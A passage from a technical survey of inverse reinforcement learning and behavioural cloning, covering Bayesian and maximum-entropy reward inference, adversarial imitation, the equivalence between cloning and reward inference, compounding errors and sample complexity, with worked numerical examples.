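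They also bound the number of demonstrations needed. With $k$ features, the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it sees

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories. For 64 features, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a tolerated loss of 1 out of a possible 100, that is about ten million. The bound is very pessimistic. In a 128 by 128 grid world with 64 features, a few trajectories brought the learner close to the teacher, and methods that copied the teacher's actions needed far more.

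In a second test, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice", avoiding other cars, and "nasty", trying to hit them. Judged by eye, the algorithm reproduced every style. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one. However, after 30 rounds of the loop, a person picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

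### Keeping a belief over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), keep all the candidate reward functions and give each one a probability. They apply the Boltzmann choice rule to each action in the demonstrations, with $Q^*$ as the action's value:

$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(R)\prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i))}{\sum_{a}\exp(\beta Q^*(s_i,a))}$$

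$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of observed states and actions. The prior $P(R)$ can express what the designer already knows, for example that most states have a reward near zero, or that only a few states are goals.

The learner must then choose a policy given a probability distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward function under that distribution, because the return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards.

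This makes the learner cautious where it should be. In the roadworks example, the pavement is worth −10 and the short cut is worth $5 - w$. If the learner thinks that $w = 4$ and $w = 400$ are equally likely, the average $w$ is 202, so the short cut is worth −197 on average and the robot takes the pavement. The pavement scores 11 points less than the short cut if $w$ is 4, but 385 more if $w$ is 400. The robot would take the short cut through the flowers only if it gave $w = 400$ a probability below about 3%.

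Ramachandran and Amir approximate the belief over rewards by sampling from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, makes a small random change to the current reward function, then accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new function explains the demonstrations. Over many steps, it visits each function roughly in proportion to its probability.

They tested it on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect teacher. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The estimated rewards were closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less return. The true rewards were drawn from a simple random distribution, which makes the test easier than inferring a real teacher's preferences.

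### Maximum entropy over whole trips

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to matching feature totals but remove the ambiguity. Many distributions over trajectories have the teacher's average totals. They choose the one with the highest entropy, for the same reason that Jeon and colleagues later gave for the Boltzmann rule, and the result has the same form:

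$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top \Phi(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}$$

$\Phi(\tau)$ holds the feature totals of trajectory $\tau$, and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerators over all trajectories. The learner fits $\theta$ by gradient ascent on the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient is the teacher's average feature totals minus the model's, so the learner stops when the two match. Matching them gives Abbeel and Ng's guarantee with a single policy instead of a collection.

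The method also avoids a quirk of the choice-by-choice model that Ramachandran and Amir used. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. At A, the driver has two equally good options, so the choice-by-choice model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. These probabilities can differ on the return trip. Because the method takes entropy over whole trips, it gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

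The 2008 method can predict the teacher's choices badly when outcomes are random. Suppose a road is always worth 6, and a drawbridge is worth 10 if it is down and 0 if it is up, with equal chances. The bridge is worth 5 on average, so a teacher should usually take the road. To keep the computation manageable, Ziebart and colleagues weight each trajectory by $\exp(\text{return})$ times the probability of its outcomes. That gives the bridge a weight of about 11,000 and the road about 400, so the model predicts that the teacher takes the bridge 96% of the time, as if the teacher could choose whether the bridge is down.

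*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) fixed this by counting only the randomness in the teacher's own choices, each made with the information available at that moment. With this *causal* entropy, the bridge gets 27%. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) corrects a repeat of the mistake, a published claim that the formula for a world without randomness also holds in a world with randomness.

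### The soft-optimal policy

The policy that comes out of this reasoning is the *soft-optimal policy*, which maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the action choice in a state and $\alpha$ is the weight on it. Three equations describe the solution, here in the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) gives for $V$ and $\pi$:

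$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha\big)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and continuing in the same way, and $s'$ is the next state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that these are the usual equations for an optimal policy, with a "soft" maximum in place of the ordinary one. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the soft maximum becomes the ordinary one and the policy always takes the best action. The soft-optimal policy is the Boltzmann rule applied to $Q$, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$.

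$V$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is also the value of the state, including future entropy. With $\alpha = 1$ and three routes worth 2, 1 and 0, $V = \log(e^2 + e + 1) = 2.41$, of which 1.58 is the average reward and 0.83 is the entropy. The probability of the first route is $\exp(2 - 2.41)$, or 0.665, as in the earlier table of demonstrated routes.

The entropy term also solves the three-route puzzle. The shared stretch leads to two equally good routes, so its value is $\log 2$ higher than that of the third route, which makes the driver twice as likely to start down it.

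### A game between a reward and a policy

Fitting a reward to a soft-optimal teacher has a second description, which many later algorithms use. Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ under $R$, and $H(\pi)$ for its total discounted entropy. The learner solves

$$\min_R \Big[\max_\pi \big(J(\pi,R) + \alpha H(\pi)\big) - J(\pi_E,R)\Big]$$

where $\pi_E$ is the teacher's policy. The inner maximum is the best score anyone could get under $R$, and the last term is what the teacher gets. The learner is looking for the reward function under which the teacher falls least short of the best.

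This is the same as making the demonstrations as probable as possible. Under the soft-optimal policy, the log-probability of an action is $(Q - V)/\alpha$. Substituting the equation for $Q$ and summing along a trajectory cancels every $V$ except the first. This leaves the teacher's return minus the value of the starting state, all divided by $\alpha$. The value of the starting state is the inner maximum.

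In the example where the teacher demonstrates route 1, the gap is 2.41 − 2 = 0.41 if the teacher dislikes the park and 3.41 − 2 = 1.41 if the teacher loves it, so the first hypothesis fits better.

Without limits on the reward functions, the learner could close the gap with an uninformative reward, as the earlier equivalence with cloning showed. Published methods therefore restrict or penalise the reward functions.

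If the sets of policies and rewards are convex and bounded, the order of the two players makes no difference, and one can start from the policy instead:

$$\min_\pi \max_R \; J(\pi_E,R) - J(\pi,R) - \alpha H(\pi)$$

Imitation can be framed as a game in which one player picks the reward that best distinguishes the teacher's behaviour from the learner's, and the other adjusts the policy to remove the difference. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses this form. Its reward player is a *discriminator*, a network $D(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the teacher. The policy earns more reward when the discriminator gives its behaviour a higher probability of being the teacher's.

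For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the frequencies with which teacher and learner visit $(s,a)$. Suppose the teacher takes the pavement on 90% of trips and the learner on 50%. The discriminator gives the pavement 0.64 and the flowerbed 0.17, and the learner shifts towards the pavement. Once the learner also takes it 90% of the time, both numbers are 0.5.

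At that point the policy imitates the teacher well and the reward is the same for everything, so a second robot trained from scratch on the finished discriminator would learn nothing from it. In practice the discriminator's output never becomes exactly constant, but the remaining structure reflects the learner's latest mistakes more than the teacher's goals. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a policy that copies the teacher.

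### The cost of the inner loop

All these methods use reinforcement learning as a subroutine. To judge each candidate reward, the learner has to find out how a good policy would behave under it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, call this counter-intuitive because it turns the fairly easy problem of imitation into the harder problem of reinforcement learning, which must be solved repeatedly.

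They prove that, in the worst case, the number of interactions can grow as $|\mathcal{A}|^T$, with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $T$ steps. For example, a tree with two branches at each of 30 steps has about a billion endpoints. If only one of them has a reward, reinforcement learning has to search the endpoints to find it, and the search begins again with each new reward.

The demonstrations already show where a good policy goes, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner there. They pick a random moment from the teacher's trajectories, put the learner in that state, let it take one random action, and have it follow its current policy to the end. This shows whether the action was good without the learner having to search for the state. The number of interactions per round now grows as $T^3|\mathcal{A}|^2$, which is 108,000 in the tree example, ignoring factors that depend on the accuracy required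 and on the number of policies and rewards considered.

However, mistakes can compound when the learner always starts on the teacher's path. It may do badly once it leaves that path, and its worst-case loss grows with the square of the trajectory's length instead of in proportion to it. The practical algorithm, FILTER, therefore mixes starts from the teacher's states with ordinary starts.

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on three simulated walking and running tasks and two large mazes, with ten runs of each method. In the movement tasks, each learner had 25 demonstrations. That would have been enough for cloning alone to match the teacher, so the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found strong policies with fewer interactions than an improved version of Ho and Ermon's method in four of the five tasks. Starting from the teacher's states half the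 time worked best for movement, and starting there every time worked best in the mazes, where exploring is harder.

Swamy and colleagues report these results as learning curves, and the speed-up varies by task. The method also needs a way to put the learner into any state, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road. This is easy with a language model, because anyone can restart it halfway through a good answer.

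Others have made the inner loop cheaper instead of shorter:

- PolicyWalk carries the current optimal policy along from one candidate reward to the next and repairs it only when the change has made some other action better.
- Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the likelihood changes with the reward while pretending that the optimal policy stays fixed. In their tests this saved considerable time and hardly affected the results.
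- *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) samples values of $Q$ instead of rewards. Going from $Q$ to the reward takes one subtraction, $R = Q - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V]$, whereas going from the reward to $Q$ means solving the whole decision problem.

### Using the reward somewhere else

Cloning takes much less computation than recovering a reward, so an explicit reward is worthwhile only if it has other advantages. One is that it can be reused. Ziebart and colleagues showed this with data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the reward was a weighted sum of 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and sharpness of turns. Each trip had its own destination and so was a slightly different decision problem, but the same weights applied to all of them.

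They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. In the table, "time-based" predicts the quickest route, "maximum margin" uses weights chosen to make the demonstrated routes better than the alternatives by a clear margin, and "turn by turn" is the choice-by-choice model.

| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips at least 90% matched |
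|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn by turn, best variant | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learned weights beat the quickest route by six percentage points of distance. The choice of learning method mattered less, as maximum entropy beat the next best method by about one point. The result supports reusing the weights across destinations in one city, with the same drivers and roads, but the experiment did not test a new city or a different vehicle.

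In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Fu, Luo and Levine restructured the discriminator so that it provides a reward that is still usable after training. They then used that reward to train new policies in simulations where the environment or the robot's body had changed. The rewards transferred best when they depended only on the state, because a reward that depends on actions tends to encode how the original environment worked.

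### Doing better than the teacher

An explicit reward could also let the learner outperform its teacher. Feature matching can't be relied on to do this, because a learner that matches the teacher's feature totals earns the same reward as the teacher. Suppose the three routes are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a teacher with $\beta = 1$. The teacher averages 1.58, and so does a learner that matches it. A learner that has inferred the three values can set $\alpha$ close to zero when it optimises, take route 1 almost every time and earn nearly 2.

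That is an improvement if the teacher took the other routes by mistake. But if the teacher took route 2 on days when there was a letter to post, the learner now fails to do something the teacher wanted.

Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver tried to hit other cars, and the policy learned from that driver did so slightly better, with a collision score of 0.133 against the driver's 0.117. The improvement was probably accidental, since there were only two minutes of driving to learn from and the algorithm was designed to match the driver.

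In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) gave a learner poor demonstrations of Atari games and simulated robot tasks, ranked from worst to best, and trained a reward that increased along the ranking. Policies optimised for that reward often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The ranking was important because the learner could infer from it which changes in behaviour were improvements, which it could not have done from unranked demonstrations.

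### Language models

The case for inverse reinforcement learning is less obvious for language models, because cloning already works well and good demonstrations are plentiful. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) was an early large-scale attempt with language. Pairs of people played 610,608 episodes in a virtual room of toys, with one giving instructions or asking questions and the other responding. Agents trained with ideas from inverse reinforcement learning and extra training objectives behaved better than agents trained only to predict people's actions.

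Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) removed much of the extra computation in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They added a term to the ordinary next-token training loss that links the value of each token to the value of what follows it, and could train on a fixed set of demonstrations without generating new text. The models did well on the tasks and kept more variety in their answers than models trained with plain supervised fine-tuning.

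Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, used demonstrations to train a separate reward model. They trained it to tell apart two sets of machine-written answers, one from before fine-tuning on the demonstrations and one from after. A reward model trained to tell the demonstrations from the language model's own answers can rely on superficial differences in style. Optimising the resulting reward worked well in tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, and nobody had to compare answers.

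In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They treated models trained to avoid toxic text as the teacher and recovered rewards from their outputs. The best of these rewards agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, which is still far from a full account of what the models learned in training.

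## Behavioural cloning as reward inference

Although behavioural cloning uses no reward, it is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning over rewards of the form $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The proof of this equivalence explains why a cloned policy can do well in the conditions where the demonstrations were recorded and badly outside them.

### Fitting a policy to the teacher's actions

From a set of candidate policies, cloning selects the one that makes the teacher's recorded actions most probable. For $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, it minimises the *log loss*:

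$$L_{\text{clone}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* derives this loss from the goal of matching the teacher's whole distribution over trajectories. The derivation starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p_E \,\|\, p_\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_E}\big[\log p_E(\tau) - \log p_\pi(\tau)\big]$$

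Here $p_E$ is the teacher's distribution and $p_\pi$ the learner's. The first logarithm does not depend on $\pi$. The second is a sum of the log probabilities of the environment and of the policy, and only the policy's depend on $\pi$. Minimising the log loss therefore also minimises the KL divergence.

Suppose the delivery teacher makes 100 trips and takes route 1 on 67 of them, route 2 on 24 and route 3 on 9. If the learner can choose any policy, the one that minimises the log loss takes the routes with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A policy that never took route 3 would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to nine of the recorded trips. A clone therefore keeps the teacher's rare choices along with the common ones, whether or not the rare ones were mistakes.

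### The equivalence, step by step

In their proof, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the log loss with the min-max loss from inverse reinforcement learning, which is the best possible score under a reward function minus the teacher's score. They assume trajectories of fixed length with no discounting, so the value after the last step is zero.

Start with any reward function $R$ and its soft-optimal policy $\pi_R$. Under that policy, $\alpha \log \pi_R(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state gives

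$$-\alpha \log \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t) = V(s_t) - R(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t]$$

The last term is an average over the states that could have come next, but a demonstration contains only the state that did come next. Define the difference between them as

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t]$$

This is the teacher's luck at step $t$. It is positive when the environment happens to move the teacher to a better state than the action leads to on average. Substituting it in gives

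$$-\alpha \log \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t) = V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}) - R(s_t,a_t) + \delta_t$$

Summing along the trajectory again cancels every $V$ except $V(s_1)$, which equals $J^*(R)$, the best possible score averaged over starting states, plus a term $\delta_0$ for luck in the starting state. The result is the *return decomposition*:

$$-\alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t) = \Big[J^*(R) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t$$

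The left side is $\alpha$ times the log loss of $\pi_R$ on this trajectory, and the bracket is the min-max loss of $R$ on the same trajectory. The two differ only by the luck terms.

Now start from a policy $\pi$ instead, and give the learner the reward $R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$.

1. At the last step nothing follows, so $Q(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Then $V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha) = \alpha \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$. The probabilities add up to 1, so $V(s) = \alpha \log 1 = 0$.
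2. At the step before, the next state is worth 0 wherever the action leads. So $Q$ is again $\alpha \log \pi$ and $V$ is again 0. The same argument works for every earlier step.
3. The soft-optimal policy is $\exp((Q - V)/\alpha)$, which is now $\pi$ itself. Every policy is soft-optimal for its own reward.
4. Since $V$ is 0 in every state, no state is luckier than another. All the luck terms are zero, and so is $J^*(R)$.

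The min-max loss of this reward therefore equals $\alpha$ times the log loss of $\pi$ on every trajectory and in every environment, random or not. Candidate policies and these rewards correspond one to one, so the policy with the lowest log loss gives the reward with the lowest min-max loss. Cloning over a set of policies $\pi$ is the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards $\alpha \log \pi$.

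### Going the other way

Cloning can also start from a set of reward functions, such as all weighted sums of minutes and flowerbeds, and search only the soft-optimal policies they produce. The values are no longer zero, so the luck terms remain. The luck terms average to zero for any state and action, so the two losses agree on average over all the trajectories the teacher could produce. On a finite set of demonstrations, they are sure to agree only if the environment is deterministic.

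The drawbridge example shows the difference. As before, the road is worth 6 and the bridge is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. With $\alpha = 1$, the best soft score is $\log(e^6 + e^5) = 6.31$, and the soft-optimal policy takes the bridge 27% of the time. Suppose the teacher takes the bridge once.

| | Bridge down | Bridge up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max loss | −3.69 | 6.31 | 1.31 |
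| Luck | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Log loss | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The log loss depends only on what the teacher chose, while the min-max loss also depends on the position of the bridge, which the teacher did not control. The effect of the bridge's position disappears only over many trips.

The log loss also has a disadvantage. The min-max loss is convex in the reward, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. In environments with random transitions, the log loss of the soft-optimal policies need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem with two states, two actions and one demonstration. Two reward functions have log losses of 1.29 and 1.48, but the function halfway between them has a loss of 1.64, so gradient descent starting from the worse one could fail to reach the better one.

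### What the implied reward contains

Suppose the teacher really has a reward function $R$ and chooses among actions by the Boltzmann rule, with reliability $\beta$, applied to $Q$. Suppose also that the clone copies the teacher perfectly. With $\alpha = 1/\beta$, the clone's reward is

$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

So the clone's reward for an action already includes the value of wherever that action led during the demonstrations, and therefore depends on the layout of the demonstration environment.

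For example, a delivery robot stands at a fork. The left turn leads to the customer's door, for a reward of 3, and the right turn leads to a pond, for a reward of 0. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ turns left 95% of the time, and $V$ at the fork is $\log(e^3 + 1) = 3.05$. Then the council rebuilds the paths so that the left turn leads to the pond and the right turn leads to the door.

| | Left | Right |
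|---|---|---|
| Original paths lead to | Door | Pond |
| True value | 3 | 0 |
| Clone's reward | −0.05 | −3.05 |
| Rebuilt paths lead to | Pond | Door |
| True value | 0 | 3 |
| Clone's reward | −0.05 | −3.05 |

A learner that had recovered the true reward, 3 for the door and 0 for the pond, would plan again and turn right. The clone's reward is still 3 points higher for the left turn, so a robot that optimises it drives into the pond 95% of the time. If the robot optimises harder, with $\alpha$ close to zero, it ends up in the pond on every trip.

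Before the rebuilding, the extra terms in the clone's reward, $\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$, cancelled along a trajectory. On average they changed every policy's return by the same amount, so they didn't affect which policy was best. After the rebuilding, the left turn leads to a state worth 0, but the clone's reward still counts it as leading to a state worth 3, so the terms no longer cancel.

### Optimising the clone's reward

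In the three-route example, the routes are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the teacher has $\beta = 1$. The clone's rewards are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. These are the true rewards minus 2.41, so in this single choice the clone has the teacher's preferences right. What the learner earns then depends on the entropy weight it uses when it optimises them:

| Entropy weight | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Average true reward |
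|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ (the clone) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.58 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1.85 |
| $\alpha$ close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first row matches the teacher because a soft-optimal learner with $\alpha = 1/\beta$ follows the teacher's Boltzmann rule. During inference, the learner treats the teacher's trips along routes 2 and 3 as mistakes, and during optimisation it adds back just enough randomness to make the same mistakes.

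The lower rows show how a learner could do better than the teacher using only the clone's probabilities. Lowering a language model's *temperature* has a similar effect, because it sharpens the model's preference for likely tokens. In a single choice, this is the same as reducing $\alpha$. Over many steps it generally is not, because temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, while a soft-optimal learner with a smaller $\alpha$ would sharpen the probabilities of whole answers.

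### What cloning assumes

The equivalence makes it easier to say what someone takes for granted when they use a clone to do what the teacher wants.

The first assumption is that the teacher's behaviour, including its mistakes and randomness, is the right target. Osa and colleagues point out that recordings often contain unnecessary motions that a robot should not imitate, and that many methods assume a single expert. A clone trained on the two household members who always take different routes would choose between the routes at random.

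Cloning also assumes that actions lead to the same places as in the recording. The rebuilt paths break this assumption, although the teacher's wishes have not changed.

Finally, the learner must have the same observations and abilities as the teacher. Suppose a teacher can hear cars coming round a blind corner and waits at the crossing when one is coming, which happens on 30% of trips. The robot has only a camera, which cannot see round the corner. The best clone waits on a random 30% of trips, and so drives out in front of 70% of the cars. More demonstrations would not help. Different bodies cause similar problems, since a robot on wheels cannot copy a teacher who steps over a kerb. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* largely avoided this problem by having people and agents control the same virtual robot in much the same way.

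### Is the equivalence empty?

An obvious objection is that if every policy is soft-optimal for some reward, calling cloning reward inference means nothing. Someone who flips a coin at every junction has no preference about which way to turn, but the theorem still gives each turn a reward of $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. If a reward can be found for any behaviour, we learn nothing about the teacher by finding one.

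The theorem is useful for comparing methods, even though the objection is right about what a clone shows about its teacher's wishes. Cloning with unrestricted policies is inverse reinforcement learning in which any action in any state can have almost any reward. So if inverse reinforcement learning does better than such a clone, the advantage must come from restricting the rewards. In a town with 1,000 two-way junctions, the unrestricted clone must learn 1,000 separate probabilities. If the reward depends only on minutes and flowerbeds, the learner has only two weights to learn, and every junction provides evidence about both.

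*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives a more dramatic example, in which the learner imitates a very strong Go player. If the learner's candidate rewards can depend only on who won, it infers that the player wants to win. It can then find out by trial and error how to win from positions that are not in the player's games, where an unrestricted clone has no evidence about what to do. It may learn more about good play this way than those games contained.

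A restriction on the candidate rewards can also be wrong. If the teacher avoids noisy streets and the candidate rewards include only minutes and flowerbeds, no weights on those two features will explain the teacher's routes. A clone would copy the quiet routes without needing a reward term for noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make roughly this distinction. Computation aside, they prefer inverse reinforcement learning when a simple reward explains the teacher but the policy is hard to describe directly, and cloning when the policy has a simple form that no reward in the chosen set would produce.

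Conversely, restricting the rewards also restricts the policies to those that are soft-optimal for some permitted reward. Within the demonstration environment, inverse reinforcement learning therefore amounts to cloning with a well-chosen set of candidate policies, and the learner has to know or explore the environment to identify them. The environment has to change before an explicit reward gives the learner anything that cloning could not.

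### Errors that accumulate

So far we have assumed that the clone copies its teacher perfectly. In practice, it makes errors, and covariate shift can compound them. The resulting loss depends on how the errors interact with the length of the task.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the clone's average error rate in the states that the teacher visits, and suppose that each of the $T$ steps is worth between 0 and 1. The difference in return between teacher and clone satisfies an exact identity, the *performance difference lemma*:

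$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi_E}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi_E(a \mid s_t) - \pi(a \mid s_t)\big)\,Q^{\pi}(s_t,a)\Big]$$

The states come from the teacher's trajectories, on which the clone was trained, so the differences in action probabilities are small. But $Q^\pi$ is the return from taking an action and then letting the *clone* continue, without any entropy bonus. If the clone never recovers from an error, one wrong action can reduce the return by up to $T$. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, the total loss of return can be as large as $\varepsilon T^2$. Ross and Bagnell published this quadratic bound in 2010.

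For example, a car might make an error once in 10,000 steps on average and then stay in a ditch for the rest of the trip. It would lose an average of 48 points on a 1,000-step trip and 187 on a 2,000-step trip, almost four times as much. If each error affected only its own step, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 points.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) report in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell's inequality is tight even for an environment with three states, so it cannot be improved in general. In 2011 Ross and colleagues published DAgger, the remedy mentioned earlier, in which the teacher marks the right action in the states the learner reaches.

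DAgger works because the performance difference lemma also holds with the teacher and learner exchanged. The states can come from the learner's trajectories, provided that $Q$ then describes the *teacher* continuing after the learner's action. The loss from an error is now the reward that an expert could not recover afterwards. Let $\kappa$ be the largest such loss. It is small for a car drifting towards the kerb, because a good driver would steer back, and large for a car on a cliff road. DAgger's total loss grows in proportion to $\kappa T$ instead of $T^2$, so it doesn't help much when $\kappa$ is large, as on the cliff road.

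Practitioners kept using plain cloning anyway, mostly without the trouble that the quadratic bound would suggest. Foster and colleagues offer an explanation by comparing whole trajectories instead of single steps. If the teacher is deterministic, teacher and clone follow the same path until their first disagreement. The chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whether the teacher or the clone chooses the actions, so the change from the teacher's states to the clone's adds no loss. After a disagreement, the clone can lose at most $G$, the largest total reward possible in a trajectory. The loss is therefore at most $G$ times the chance of any disagreement.

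The log loss controls that chance directly, because it fits the distribution over whole trajectories. With $N$ candidate policies that include the teacher's, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - p$,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8G\,\log(2N/p)}{n}$$

The length of the task affects the bound only through $G$. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, $p = 0.05$ and 1,000 steps worth up to 1 point each, the clone loses at most 14 points out of 1,000. The older bound gives about 1,700 points before any constant factor, which is more than the total available.

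This is consistent with the example of the car in the ditch, since the loss does grow with the square of the length when the error rate is fixed. But longer demonstrations also contain more actions to learn from, so if one network handles every step, its error rate per step can fall as the demonstrations get longer. If a separate policy handles each step, the number of candidate policies grows with the length, and the loss again grows with the square of the length. Most applied work, including language modelling, uses one network for all steps.

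Foster and colleagues also prove that in this setting an interactive method such as DAgger cannot do better in general, even in an environment with two states and two actions where a mistake loses at most one point. Their experiments fit the theory. They cloned policies trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider, and varied the length of the task. With rewards scaled to be comparable, the clone's loss did not grow with length, and in BeamRider it fell slightly. In small language-generation tests the loss was also largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut.

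The main condition is that the candidates include the teacher's policy, which they don't for the robot that cannot hear the traffic. The paper says that cloning's instability and the benefits of interaction probably do occur in practice, for reasons that the theory's assumptions are too coarse to capture. A learner can also get some of these benefits without asking the teacher for more labels. The agents in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* learned how to act from cloning, while a discriminator rewarded them for staying in situations that looked like those of human players. The discriminator was trained on what agents and people saw, not on what they did.

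### How many demonstrations a random teacher needs

For a deterministic teacher, Foster and colleagues' bound on the learner's loss falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so twice as many demonstrations halve it. For a teacher who chooses at random, the bound falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Once the learner has seen a deterministic teacher turn left at a junction, it knows what the teacher does there, but it has to see a random teacher pass the same junction many times to estimate how often they turn left.

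The slow part of the bound depends on the variance in the value of the teacher's choices. If the teacher picks at random between equally good routes, the variance is zero and the fast rate returns, because it doesn't matter if the clone gets the proportions wrong. In the three-route example the variance is 0.42. Cloning therefore learns slowly from the Boltzmann teacher, the same teacher that allows cloning to be interpreted as reward inference.

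Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also found fast rates for random teachers, but for the distance between the learner's and the teacher's distributions over trajectories. They study rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features, and prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions and the squared error in the weights both fall as $1/n$ once there are enough demonstrations. Earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning gave a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ that worsened with the square of the task's length. If no permitted reward explains the teacher exactly, the $1/n$ rate applies to the gap between the learner and the best permitted reward.

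In a deterministic environment, if some permitted reward explains the teacher's behaviour, the KL divergence is roughly $d/2n$ for large $n$. With 22 features, as in the study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and 1,000 trips, that is 0.011, so the learner's probability of taking any given route differs from the teacher's by at most about 7 percentage points. This is consistent with the slow rate for random teachers, because the bound on this difference shrinks only with the square root of the KL divergence.

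Foster and colleagues obtain the same $d/n$ rate for cloning with a policy that has $d$ weights. So in a deterministic environment, the number of demonstrations needed depends on how many weights the learner has to fit, and hardly at all on whether those weights describe a reward or a policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that no method can estimate the weights faster than a rate of $1/n$ in this setting. In a random environment, chance adds noise to the min-max loss, and the learner may need more data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for random environments can use the data as efficiently as possible and still run in a reasonable time. Their paper contains no experiments.

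## Comparisons, reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Training on comparisons usually estimates a reward explicitly, with a reward model, whereas behavioural cloning only implies one. The model's training loss follows directly from the Boltzmann choice rule.

### From the choice rule to a training loss

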